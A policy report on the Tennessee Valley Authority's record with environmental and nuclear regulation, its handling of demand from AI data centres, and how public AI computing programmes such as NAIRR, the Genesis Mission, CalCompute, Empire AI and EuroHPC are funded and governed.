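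Citizen groups sued the TVA that year, with support from Alabama, Kentucky and the EPA. David Freeman, who became chairman in 1978, wanted to settle, and the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. *TVA's Clean Air Settlement With EPA* (GAO, 1980) put the total cost at about $6.1 billion over the remaining lives of ten plants. Cleaner coal accounted for 56 percent of this, buying pollution-control equipment for 14 percent and running it for 30 percent. *Second-generation conflict in the Tennessee Valley* (Jolley, 2000) gives a compliance cost of $760 million, which probably covers mainly the equipment.

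Some of the TVA's objections had merit. The case for scrubbers at its Cumberland plant depended on a computer model of how pollution spreads, and the model turned out to contain errors. The TVA cancelled the project after spending almost $19 million.

The TVA resisted the sulphur rules but complied fairly quickly with the EPA's limits on the warm water that power stations release into rivers. Durant (1981) compared the two cases in *EPA, TVA and Pollution Control*. The TVA was publicly owned in both, so public ownership cannot explain the resistance by itself. One factor Durant considered was how closely a rule touched the agency's mission, and the sulphur rules directly threatened cheap power. Durant wrote about the dispute again in 1983, with Michael Fitzgerald and Larry Thomas, and in a 1985 book he was still optimistic that one government agency could regulate another.

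### Nuclear safety and the shutdown of 1985

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the TVA's first reactors, had a conflict of interest. In 1954 Congress had told it both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. The commission was also one of the TVA's largest customers. In the early 1970s, public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted the systems would work, and that their managers had discouraged them from saying so.

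Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. The same conflict of interest could arise if a government agency both ran AI systems and inspected them.

Two months later, the first serious accident under the new regulator happened at a TVA plant, Browns Ferry in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, but operators used other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water.

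By August 1985 the TVA had shut down all five of its licensed reactors. The three at Browns Ferry had stopped by March after repeated equipment and operating problems. The TVA then shut down the two at Sequoyah because it could not show that their electrical equipment would keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. At Watts Bar, which was still under construction, an outside firm interviewed employees and collected about 5,000 concerns, many of them about the quality of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found serious weaknesses in the TVA's management and told it to correct them before restarting any reactor.

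The Sequoyah reactors restarted in 1988, and those at Browns Ferry followed in 1991, 1995 and 2007. The last one stood idle for 22 years, partly for safety reasons and partly because the TVA had overestimated demand and had little need for it for much of that time.

Private operators had serious failures too. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The commission could be equally strict with the TVA because it controlled the licences. An idle reactor costs any owner, public or private, a great deal of money.

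### The coal-ash spill at Kingston

Coal plants also produce ash, which contains small amounts of arsenic and other toxic metals. At its Kingston plant in Tennessee, the TVA mixed the ash with water and stored it in an 84-acre pond behind an earth dike. The dike collapsed on 22 December 2008. More than a billion gallons of wet ash poured into the Emory River and over nearby land, where it was up to 12 feet deep, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Outside the Law* (2009). The spill destroyed homes but killed nobody that night. The TVA bought 145 neighbouring properties and expected to spend more than $1.2 billion on the cleanup.

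In *The End Game of Deregulation*, McGarity and Steinzor (2012) name a poorly reinforced dike as the immediate cause. Engineers the TVA hired to investigate found that the agency had piled loose, wet ash ever higher on a weak layer of fine ash until that layer gave way.

The Environmental Integrity Project campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the harshest criticisms it cites come from the TVA's own inspector general. He found that the TVA had decades earlier rejected proposals to fix the pond, and that it had designed its inquiry after the spill to limit its legal liability. In 2012 a federal judge held the TVA liable to property owners because it had not followed its own policies for inspecting and maintaining the dikes. He concluded that doing so might have prevented the collapse.

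The evidence on the cleanup workers' illnesses is less complete. About 900 people worked at the site, where the TVA had hired Jacobs Engineering to oversee safety. From 2013, workers sued Jacobs, alleging that its managers had told them the ash was safe and refused them dust masks. Many had developed cancer or lung or heart disease, and some had died. Jacobs denied responsibility.

In 2018 a jury found that Jacobs had failed to take reasonable care of the workers, and that this failure could have caused the kinds of illness they had. A later trial was to decide whether it had made each worker ill. Jacobs argued that, as the TVA's contractor, it shared a federal agency's protection from lawsuits, but an appeals court rejected this in 2022. Jacobs settled with more than 200 workers in 2023, before any jury had considered the individual cases, so the courts never decided whether the ash had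 caused any particular worker's illness or death.

Soon after the spill, a writer at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that it disproved the idea that public bodies look after the environment better because they don't seek profits. That is a fair argument against the view that public ownership is enough, but private companies spill ash too. In 2014 Duke Energy released about 39,000 tons of ash into the Dan River in North Carolina. Duke pleaded guilty to federal crimes at several plants and agreed to pay $102 million. Tennessee fined the TVA $11.5 million for its far larger spill, and the federal government did not prosecute the TVA.

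### Do public bodies break the rules more often?

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) looked for a general pattern in EPA records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. These industries have many public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

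They then estimated how much difference public ownership made, adjusting for the state, the year, the facility's past violations and the income, poverty and racial makeup of the surrounding county. They also adjusted for features such as a plant's size or a utility's water source.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any violation of the Clean Air Act in a year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
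| High-priority violation of the Clean Air Act | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations by water utilities | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any punishment for breaking the Clean Air Act | 1 percent less likely | No |
| A fine for breaking the Clean Air Act | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3 percent less likely | No |

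The differences in air pollution violations are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke some rule in a given year, and about 5 percent had high-priority violations. Public ownership raised the likelihood of each by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large air pollution sources from every industry, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to how varied those facilities are.

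Research on water utilities has produced mixed results. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro point out that the 2008 analysis did show several differences between public and private utilities. In 2018 Allaire, Wu and Lall studied 17,900 water systems over more than three decades and found that private ownership was associated with better compliance.

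This does not prove that public managers care less about safety. Konisky told UPI (2015) that public bodies often find it harder to raise the money they need to comply, since a town council, for instance, may have to persuade voters to accept higher water bills. That explanation is weaker for the TVA, which sets its own rates. The study also offers little direct evidence on organisations like the TVA, because only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal and most of the others belonged to local governments.

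### Why one government body struggles to punish another

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by comparing the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. Suppose a pollution control costs $10 million and the fine for operating without it is $40 million. A company with a 50 percent chance of being fined faces an expected fine of $20 million, so it installs the control. If a public agency has only a 20 percent chance of being fined, its expected fine is $8 million, and breaking the rule is cheaper.

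Regulators have several reasons to go easier on a public agency. They may rely on its services or see its managers as colleagues. The public that the regulator is supposed to protect ends up paying any fine, and closing an essential service is rarely realistic. The agency may also have allies in the legislature who can overturn a regulator's decision, as the TVA did over the Tellico Dam.

The TVA's next dispute with the EPA shows how large this advantage can be. In November 1999 the EPA accused the TVA of modifying coal units at nine plants without the permits that would have required modern pollution controls. The EPA sued seven private utilities over similar alleged violations, but it could only send the TVA an order. According to the Department of Justice's *EPA v. TVA*, this was because the government held that courts cannot hear a dispute between two agencies whose leaders both serve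 at the president's pleasure.

The Justice Department also told the TVA not to sue the EPA, but the TVA sued anyway. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not punish anyone merely for disobeying such an order, because the accused had no proper chance to contest the violation in court. The order therefore had no legal force. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2004.

Private groups could sue the TVA, but they could not make it pay fines for past violations. The Eleventh Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2005) concerned the Colbert plant in Alabama. The TVA conceded that smoke there had exceeded the state's limit in 8,933 six-minute periods over five years, although the court held that the earlier readings could not prove violations. The court allowed the groups to seek an order stopping further violations but ruled out fines for past ones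 because of sovereign immunity, which protects the government from claims it has not clearly agreed to face.

Congress could remove the TVA's immunity from such fines, since it has already accepted them in the law on hazardous waste. The Environmental Integrity Project argues that immunity exists to protect taxpayers, who no longer fund the TVA. That is a good argument for removing it, but ratepayers would still pay the fines, and they didn't choose the managers responsible. Tying executives' bonuses to compliance would probably put more pressure on the people who make the decisions.

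The EPA, four states and several citizen groups settled with the TVA in 2011, more than eleven years after the original order. The TVA agreed to spend $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls, and EPA's *Tennessee Valley Authority Clean Air Act Settlement* estimated that the agreement would prevent 1,200 to 3,000 premature deaths a year. The TVA also agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and spend $350 million on environmental projects, according to the State of Tennessee's *TVA Agrees to Settlement to Improve Air Quality*.

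James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal foresaw this kind of difficulty in *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), which suggested that large public enterprises and widespread regulation "may be incompatible". That seems too pessimistic, because the TVA eventually installed the controls. But the settlements of both its big air pollution disputes included states or citizen groups, which did not answer to the president.

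### Cleaner power and union labour

The TVA's defenders can point to some advantages. In 2008 it had scrubbers on 30 percent of its coal capacity, compared with 16 percent at surrounding utilities, according to TVA's *Air Quality*. Some of that lead may be due to the settlement the TVA resisted in the 1970s.

Because of its old dams and reactors, the TVA also emits less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than the region's private utilities, which reduces the harm it does to people far outside the Valley. But it built those dams and reactors for flood control, cheap power and growth, and it still relies heavily on fossil fuels. *Green without Government?* (Rossi, Vandenbergh and Faucher, 2025) reports that they supplied 48 percent of its electricity.

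The TVA's unions should improve plant safety, because unionized workers can report hazards with less fear of losing their jobs. But a union can only pass on warnings, and managers have to act on them. At Watts Bar in 1985, thousands of concerns came out only after the TVA brought in an outside firm to ask workers about them.

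## How is the TVA handling demand from AI data centres?

The TVA is again deciding how much to build for customers who may not arrive, this time data centres. Tennessee's electricity use fell by an average of 0.6 percent a year for 15 years before it began to rise in 2020, according to *Powering the Boom* (2026), a report by the nonpartisan think tank ThinkTennessee. The rise is partly due to data centres, which used 7.2 times as much electricity in the TVA's region in 2025 as in 2020.

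### How large the demand is

Don Moul, then the TVA's chief executive, told investors in February 2026 that data centres had made up 18 percent of its industrial load in 2025, Utility Dive reported. The share was 1 percent about six years earlier, according to Axios' *Data center demand gut-check* (2026). The TVA expects data-centre load to double by 2030.

Data centres make up a much smaller share of the TVA's total electricity sales than of its industrial load, which excludes homes and many businesses. They used 9.2 million megawatt-hours in 2025, between 5 and 6 percent of total sales. That averages about 1,050 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

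Requests for future supply are far bigger. By July 2025 data centres had asked the TVA for 11,000 megawatts, about a third of its total demand at the peaks in early July 2026. The second part of ThinkTennessee's *Powering the Boom* (2026) also cites a count of nearly 1,340 planned data centres, worth about $912 billion, across the TVA's seven states. That count may include data centres in parts of Virginia and Georgia that the TVA does not serve.

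Neither number is a forecast. A developer planning one data centre can apply to several utilities and build wherever it can get electricity soonest. If it requests 500 megawatts from each of four utilities, they receive requests for 2,000 megawatts in total for a 500-megawatt project. Developers also tend to request all the power a site might eventually need, often before they have the money or customers for it, because a request costs little compared with a delay.

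### xAI comes to Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a supercomputer called Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The company wanted electricity sooner than the grid could deliver it, so it brought in gas turbines. That November the TVA's board approved 150 megawatts for the site through the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. The TVA estimated that this would be enough for nearly 90,000 homes, according to Yahoo.

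Gas turbines emit formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The neighbourhoods nearest the site are mostly Black and already had a lot of heavy industry. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP in the dispute, photographed 35 turbines there, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The county health department said temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year. The law centre replied that federal law contained no such exemption. The city tested the air in June and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. In July the department granted a permit for 15 turbines, and opponents appealed.

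The table sets out what neighbours could do about each decision.

| Decision | Who made it | What neighbours could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of site, 2024 | xAI, with local business leaders and officials | Very little, since the company reused a factory and the city council did not vote on it |
| 150 megawatts from the grid, November 2024 | The city's utility and the TVA's board | Write to the board or register to speak, with no right to call witnesses |
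| Turbine permit, July 2025 | The county health department | Comment at a hearing, appeal, or sue under the Clean Air Act |
| Direct supply from the TVA, August 2026 | The TVA's board | The same as for the first supply decision |

So neighbours had enforceable rights over the turbines but almost none over the electricity supply. Blocking the supply might not have helped them, because xAI could have run more turbines instead. The grid connection didn't end the pollution either. *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (Eggers, 2026) describes a campus with at least 2 gigawatts of power that still relies largely on gas turbines and is one of the region's most polluting facilities. xAI has also installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator issues the permits.

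In August 2026 the TVA's board agreed to supply the company, now called SpaceXAI, directly instead of through the city's utility. The company had asked for 100 megawatts for two facilities named Macrohard and Minihard, and it will pay for the lines and equipment that connect them, according to Techstrong IT.

### Coal, gas and the 2026 resource plan

The TVA published a draft of its long-term plan in 2024. Nashville Scene reports that the 262-page draft did not mention data centres. The board could not adopt the plan or approve new large loads while it lacked a quorum in 2025. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) discussed this problem when it considered new directors.

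Those directors soon reversed the TVA's policy on coal. The TVA had decided in 2023 to close its Cumberland coal plant in two stages by the end of 2028, and in 2024 to close its Kingston coal plant by the end of 2027. It planned to build a gas plant of about 1,500 megawatts at each site. In February 2026 the board chose to keep both coal plants and still build the gas plants.

Clean energy groups pointed out that the TVA had justified the gas plants as replacements for coal, according to Insurance Journal's *TVA Now Ready to Reverse Plans on Closing Two Coal-Fired Power Plants* (2026). The TVA replied that demand had grown and regulations had changed. Demand is a reasonable argument for keeping old plants a little longer, since they already exist and the TVA can close them if data centres don't come. But politics also mattered. Moul had told investors in May 2025 that the TVA was reconsidering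 the closures in light of President Trump's orders to help the coal industry. Delaying the closures also costs money. The TVA's own estimate for maintaining Cumberland is probably more than $730 million, according to Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026), and the federal government has so far contributed $46 million.

The TVA issued a revised plan in June 2026. *TVA considers up to 26 GW of gas-fired generation* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the region's demand was by then already growing faster than the central forecast in the draft. The TVA dropped most of the solar power and all of the wind power it had planned, and expected to run both coal plants through 2039. It took comments until 22 July. The TVA said that most of the comments it had received since 2024 were requests to cut carbon emissions faster.

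The board approved the plan's recommendations on 20 August. TVA (2026) estimates that the region will need between 11 and 32 gigawatts of additional capacity by 2040. The 21-gigawatt gap is about as large as the entire 17-reactor programme of the 1970s. A range conveys uncertainty better than the single forecast the TVA relied on then, but the TVA could use one this wide to justify almost any amount of building.

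The TVA's commitments are smaller. It plans to spend more than $13 billion through September 2029, and its budget covers 4,120 megawatts of new capacity, with another 3,000 under evaluation. It also has a federal permit to build a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee but has not decided whether to build it. Committing in stages is an improvement on the TVA's approach in the 1970s.

Recent sales are another reason for caution. Shober, of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, reports in *TVA Is Cash Rich, Still Wants Congress to Raise Its Debt Limit* that the TVA sold less electricity than it had budgeted for in the financial year that ended in September 2026. Its revenue still beat expectations, mainly because a winter storm and a hot September produced very high peaks in demand. The TVA ended the year $24 billion in debt and wants Congress to raise its $30 billion debt limit. Shober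 accepts that the limit may need to rise eventually but sees no reason to hurry. Her argument is strong, because nobody yet knows how much of the forecast demand is real.

### The data-centre rate

At the same August meeting, the board unanimously approved a separate electricity rate for data centres, which took effect on 1 October 2026. New and existing data centres will pay about 10 percent more than they otherwise would have, with the increase phased in over three years. The rate has four classes, based on how much power the customer has contracted for, according to Alabama Daily News' *TVA to raise data centers’ electricity rates*.

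New and expanding data centres that use more than 5 megawatts also pay a capacity commitment charge. Capacity is the ability to supply power when demand is highest, and the TVA must build it in advance. Tom Rice, the TVA's chief financial officer, told the board that the charge covers the extra capacity costs that the basic data-centre rate does not. If the charge is high enough and lasts long enough, data centres will pay for the power stations the TVA has to build for them.

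The rate increase alone is unlikely to drive the largest AI companies away. Eggers reports that SpaceXAI leases about 15 percent of its computing power to Anthropic for $15 billion a year. If that share uses 300 megawatts around the clock, the electricity would cost about $213 million a year at the TVA's average price of 8.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 10 percent increase would add $21 million, or about 0.14 percent of the rent. Smaller operators have thinner margins, but the TVA could probably have charged the largest ones more if its costs required it.

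### If a data centre leaves early

The TVA has to pay for a power station whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose it builds one with fixed costs of $300 million a year for 30 years, and data centres cover the full cost through their bills. If the data centres close after five years, the TVA still owes $300 million a year for another 25 years, or $7.5 billion.

If the TVA spreads this loss evenly over the roughly 160 billion kilowatt-hours its other customers buy each year, the price rises by about 0.19 cents per kilowatt-hour. A typical household in the region, which uses 13,800 kilowatt-hours a year, would pay about $26 more. The loss would be smaller if the TVA found new buyers or could cancel another plant it was about to build. It would be larger if several projects failed at once. This is a serious possibility because data centres could all lose business in the same downturn. An exit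 fee, or a contract that runs for most of the 30 years, would leave households much less to pay.

Data centres can also lower other people's bills if they use capacity that already exists. The TVA builds for the coldest and hottest days, and from 2016 to 2024 its average demand was 53 percent of its peak. ThinkTennessee estimates that raising this by ten percentage points, without adding plants, would cut rates by nearly 6 percent and save a typical household $87 a year. To achieve this, data centres would have to use less power when other demand is highest. Google has agreed to postpone some non-urgent computing for the TVA at those times. The estimate applies much less to a utility that is spending billions on new plants to serve data centres.

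### The TVA's promise, and what it left out

Mitch Graves, the TVA's chairman, said the board was making sure that families and small businesses "aren't left carrying the cost". In July, the TVA had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits large power users to paying for the infrastructure they need. The pledge is not binding, according to Glasgow News 1.

The only evidence for Graves's assurance was one slide. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *TVA’s Data Center Rate* (2026) lists what was missing, including the shortest contract a data centre can sign, any fee for leaving early and the cost study behind the 10 percent figure. It gives the example of a data centre that operates for five years and leaves other customers to pay for the remaining 45 years of a 50-year asset. Eggers likewise writes that the TVA "did not show its math". No director asked about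 these points before the vote. One director, Randy Jones, asked Rice to emphasise the TVA's support for the pledge.

The alliance is not a neutral critic, since it campaigns for clean energy and wants a moratorium on new data centres, but its complaint doesn't depend on those positions. The new rate may be adequate, but 10 percent could also be too much or far too little, and customers cannot tell which without seeing the costs. They would also struggle to challenge the rate, because a federal court held in 2022 that the TVA Act gives judges no standard for reviewing rates.

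*TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in November the TVA announced a $1.7 billion data-centre deal under the new rate. This suggests that the higher price has not deterred large customers. The deal alone doesn't show whether households are protected, which depends on how long the customer must keep paying and what it owes if it leaves.

### What neighbours can do for themselves

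So far there is little sign that data centres have raised nearby bills much. ThinkTennessee found that average bills in the parts of Tennessee with data centres rose 1.6 percent between 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.3 percent statewide. That difference is too small, and covers too short a period, to be attributed to data centres. Most of the new power stations are also still to come.

Local governments have given residents more protection than the TVA has. In July 2026 Nashville's council adopted Tennessee's first zoning rules for data centres, after disputes over projects near the city's zoo and Fisk University. Other communities have paused new projects while they write rules. A new state law also stops local governments and utilities from absorbing the infrastructure costs of data centres of 50 megawatts or more. These measures can keep a data centre away from a neighbourhood or make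 it pay for its own connection, but they do not govern how the TVA divides the cost of its power stations among its customers.

### How Virginia handles the same customers

Dominion Energy, a private utility, serves most of the data centres in northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the world. Dominion cannot set its own rates. In November 2025 the state's regulator approved a new rate class for Dominion customers with demand of 25 megawatts or more, after a formal case in which opponents could question the company's evidence.

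From January 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts. They will pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and at least 60 percent of the generating capacity, even if they use less. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 will still pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity. In August 2026, the regulator also moved more transmission costs onto large customers to reflect the 85 percent minimum, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *August 2026 Energy Law Month in Review* (2026).

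This protection is incomplete because many power stations last much longer than 14 years, and a 60 percent minimum leaves some costs uncovered if a data centre uses very little electricity. Dominion also has a private utility's usual incentive to overbuild. Virginia's households have an advantage because the regulator made the terms public and tested them, not because the utility is privately owned.

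The TVA has reason to bargain hard with data centres because it has no shareholders and its founding law puts households first. But it also wants growth in its region, and its board answers to a president who wants more coal power and faster AI development. In TVA's *Third Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Earnings Webcast* (2026), Mike Skaggs told investors he was working with the administration "to ensure we are working toward the same objectives". Public ownership made it easier for a president to change the TVA's direction, without giving ratepayers the figures they needed to judge the result. The TVA could publish its cost study and standard contract terms without waiting for Congress to give it an outside regulator.

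## How are today's public AI programmes funded and governed?

The TVA sells electricity to data centres but does not run one for the public. Several governments now pay for AI computing directly. Their programmes differ in who owns the machines, who pays for them, who allocates time on them, who sits on the governing body, and where rejected applicants and people living nearby can complain. Unlike the TVA, which covers its costs by selling electricity, none of these programmes covers its costs by selling computing.

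### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers time on computers that other organisations own. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. NSF reports that NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026.

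The original design, proposed in the NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022), gave more authority to one organisation, a "single management entity" that outside bodies would oversee and advise. NSF has instead kept most decisions for itself and hired a coordinator. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with a partner at the University of Texas. The award averages $7 million a year and covers a web portal, training, user support and liaison with the organisations that supply computers.

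NSF set out the centre's limits in its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The centre gets no money to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold the competitions that decide which machines join. An NSF programme office oversees it and will review its work after two years. Other federal agencies have seats on a steering committee. Users have a forum with an elected chair and board, but it exists to share advice and collect feedback, so it cannot change the rules for allocating computing time.

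The NAIRR's computing capacity is modest. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists about 1,360 H100-generation chips and several hundred older A100s at five federally supported university centres. NAIRR researchers probably get much less than this, because the centres also serve other users. Commenting on an earlier list, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that only part of Delta, a large system, was open to NAIRR researchers.

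Companies also donate computing capacity. In July 2025 the cloud company Voltage Park offered one million hours on H100 chips (Brooks, 2025), equivalent to running about 114 of them continuously for a year. But donated capacity is hard to plan around. Two months later, Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

The federal part depends on appropriations. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asked for $655 million for AI of all kinds, about a third less than its $965 million plan for 2025. It also said it would support moving the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. Doing so on the smaller budget would require giving the NAIRR a larger share or relying more on donors. A Senate bill would establish the NAIRR in law and have NSF's programme office develop its budget, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation.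 That would make the programme harder to abolish but would not guarantee it any money.

### How a researcher gets time on the NAIRR

Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot must work through an organisation based in the United States. They also need their own funding for staff and other costs, because the pilot supplies computing but does not pay for the research itself, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

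A researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages on the project's goal, the team's experience and the computing it needs. At least two reviewers assess the proposal in a roughly monthly round. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may offer less computing than requested or a different machine. The researcher should hear the decision within three months, and getting access takes another one to three weeks. The project must finish within 12 months and share its results openly. Researchers who only want to test their software can make a smaller request, which reviewers answer within two weeks.

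Michael and Middelkoop warn that many proposals fail because their calculations don't add up. One request they call excellent asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on a different type of chip, for about 200 training runs. The GPU-hours equal fewer than six GPUs running for a year, which is useful for a university group but far too little to train a model that could compete with those of the leading companies.

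Every organisation that supplies resources, including companies, has a representative on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. This sensibly protects researchers who plan to look for faults in a company's product, but it does not help those who need that company's donated service to do the work.

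A refused applicant can revise and resubmit the proposal at any time, but has no obvious right of appeal to anyone outside the programme. People who live near a NAIRR machine have even less recourse within the programme, because the operations centre does not run the hardware. They would have to complain to the university that does, or to local officials.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is much larger and has a different purpose, which is to speed up science with AI. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to build a shared computing platform. The department says the platform should double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025).

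The Genesis Mission answers to the president. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, coordinates the federal effort, and Darío Gil, an under secretary at the Energy Department, directs the mission. Unlike the TVA, the mission has no independent board, but Congress can still control it through the budgets of participating agencies.

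The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presents the headline figure of $5 billion as the combined commitments of more than 15 agencies, though Skinner, of the nonprofit SSTI, describes it as the maximum that 278 Energy Department projects will share. The Energy Department's own call for projects was worth $293 million, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Divided evenly among the 278 projects, that is about $1 million each, a fairly ordinary research grant.

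Some of the money was not new either. The department announced its first $320 million for the mission in December 2025. Lockwood, a specialist in scientific computing, writes that the department had "recolored" existing funding, including $79 million for a long-running scientific software programme and $16 million for a fusion experiment.

The department chose the 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, so about one in 18 succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Large teams had to include an industry partner, which helps explain why 157 companies are taking part, more than any other type of institution. The department also advertised publicly for reviewers. Lockwood thinks it did so because so many of the usual experts had applied for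 awards and so had a conflict of interest.

Companies also contribute computing and software. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million of commitments from partners. In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

The October total is about eight times the size of the department's funding call, but companies set the prices of their own services, so a credit can cost them much less than its face value. Scientists who learn to use a donor's tools may also become paying customers later. Microsoft's contribution is typical. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company is offering $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and other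 support.

Some donors also receive awards. GovCon Wire reports that IBM will provide up to $50 million of access to quantum computers and will lead one of the department's projects. There is no evidence that the donation helped IBM win the award. Still, the department is judging applications from companies whose gifts it needs, and its decisions would be easier to trust if it published how it handles such conflicts of interest.

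The government owns the national laboratories, but it increasingly shares their new AI machines with suppliers. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans to build two systems with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The larger would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In a similar deal at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, AMD and its partners would provide equipment and investment, and share the computing time with the government. These arrangements give scientists much larger machines than the NAIRR's without waiting for Congress to pay the full price. But the companies get some of the computing time, which a purely public machine would reserve for public users.

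Scientists can get computing through the Genesis Mission by joining a funded team or working with a laboratory. The laboratories also run older competitions for supercomputer time that are open to outside researchers, and teams that lose can apply again in a later round. Neighbours of a laboratory can sometimes challenge a new building under federal environmental law, but they have no say in who uses the computers inside.

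### CalCompute has a law but no budget

California has gone furthest in writing public ownership into law, but it has not built anything. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), best known for its safety rules for AI developers, also calls for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help users. The University of California is the preferred host.

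The law leaves most of the design to a consortium of 14 people. The state's Secretary of Government Operations appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on the cost, possible funding, governance and a process for choosing users, after which it dissolves.

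Labour and public-interest groups have six of the 14 seats, a much larger role than they have in the federal programmes. But the section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and CalCompute was missing from the state's budget after a May 2026 revision. An independent group that had been working with the state then formed its own consortium with the state agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). Its members include researchers from seven California universities.

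The group still plans to deliver a report by 1 January that maps the computing California already has and identifies who needs more. The report could be useful, but without an appropriation, neither the deadline nor the rules on who appoints the members have legal force. The labour and public-interest seats that the legislature voted for could therefore disappear in practice.

In November California's Government Operations Agency recommended building CalCompute so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. It proposed funding this with a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to outside verification organisations. For now, researchers cannot use CalCompute, and the state buys AI services from private companies. In June Governor Gavin Newsom announced a contract that lets state agencies buy Anthropic's assistant, Claude, at half price.

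### Empire AI belongs to its members

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and the legislature approved money for it that spring. Empire AI is a nonprofit consortium of universities and research institutes, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems. Its computers are at the University at Buffalo. The state pledged up to $275 million of the first $400 million, and the members and private donors pledged the rest. An expansion in 2025 took the total above $500 million.

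The first system, Alpha, started in late 2024 with roughly a hundred Nvidia H100s. The second, Beta, uses nearly 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The largest companies have many times more chips, but the consortium controls its own machines and does not depend on a cloud company's goodwill.

Each member gets a share of the computing time and decides which of its own researchers can use it. A Cornell professor, for example, applies to Cornell and would complain there if refused. This arrangement is simple and gives each university a reason to keep paying. But researchers at colleges outside the consortium have no equivalent way to get time, although state taxpayers supplied much of the money. The board mainly represents the members, so people living near the Buffalo site have to rely on the university and elected officials to protect their interests.

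### Europe's AI Factories

The European programme is the largest of those that own their machines outright. It belongs to EuroHPC, an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers jointly with national governments. The European Commission and each participating country have a representative on its governing board, and industry associations can advise the board.

An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre with staff who help companies and researchers use AI. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19 of them in 16 countries, and the EU and national governments had committed about €2.6 billion. The biggest machine connected with the programme, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, nearly 18 times as many as Michael and Middelkoop list for the NAIRR.

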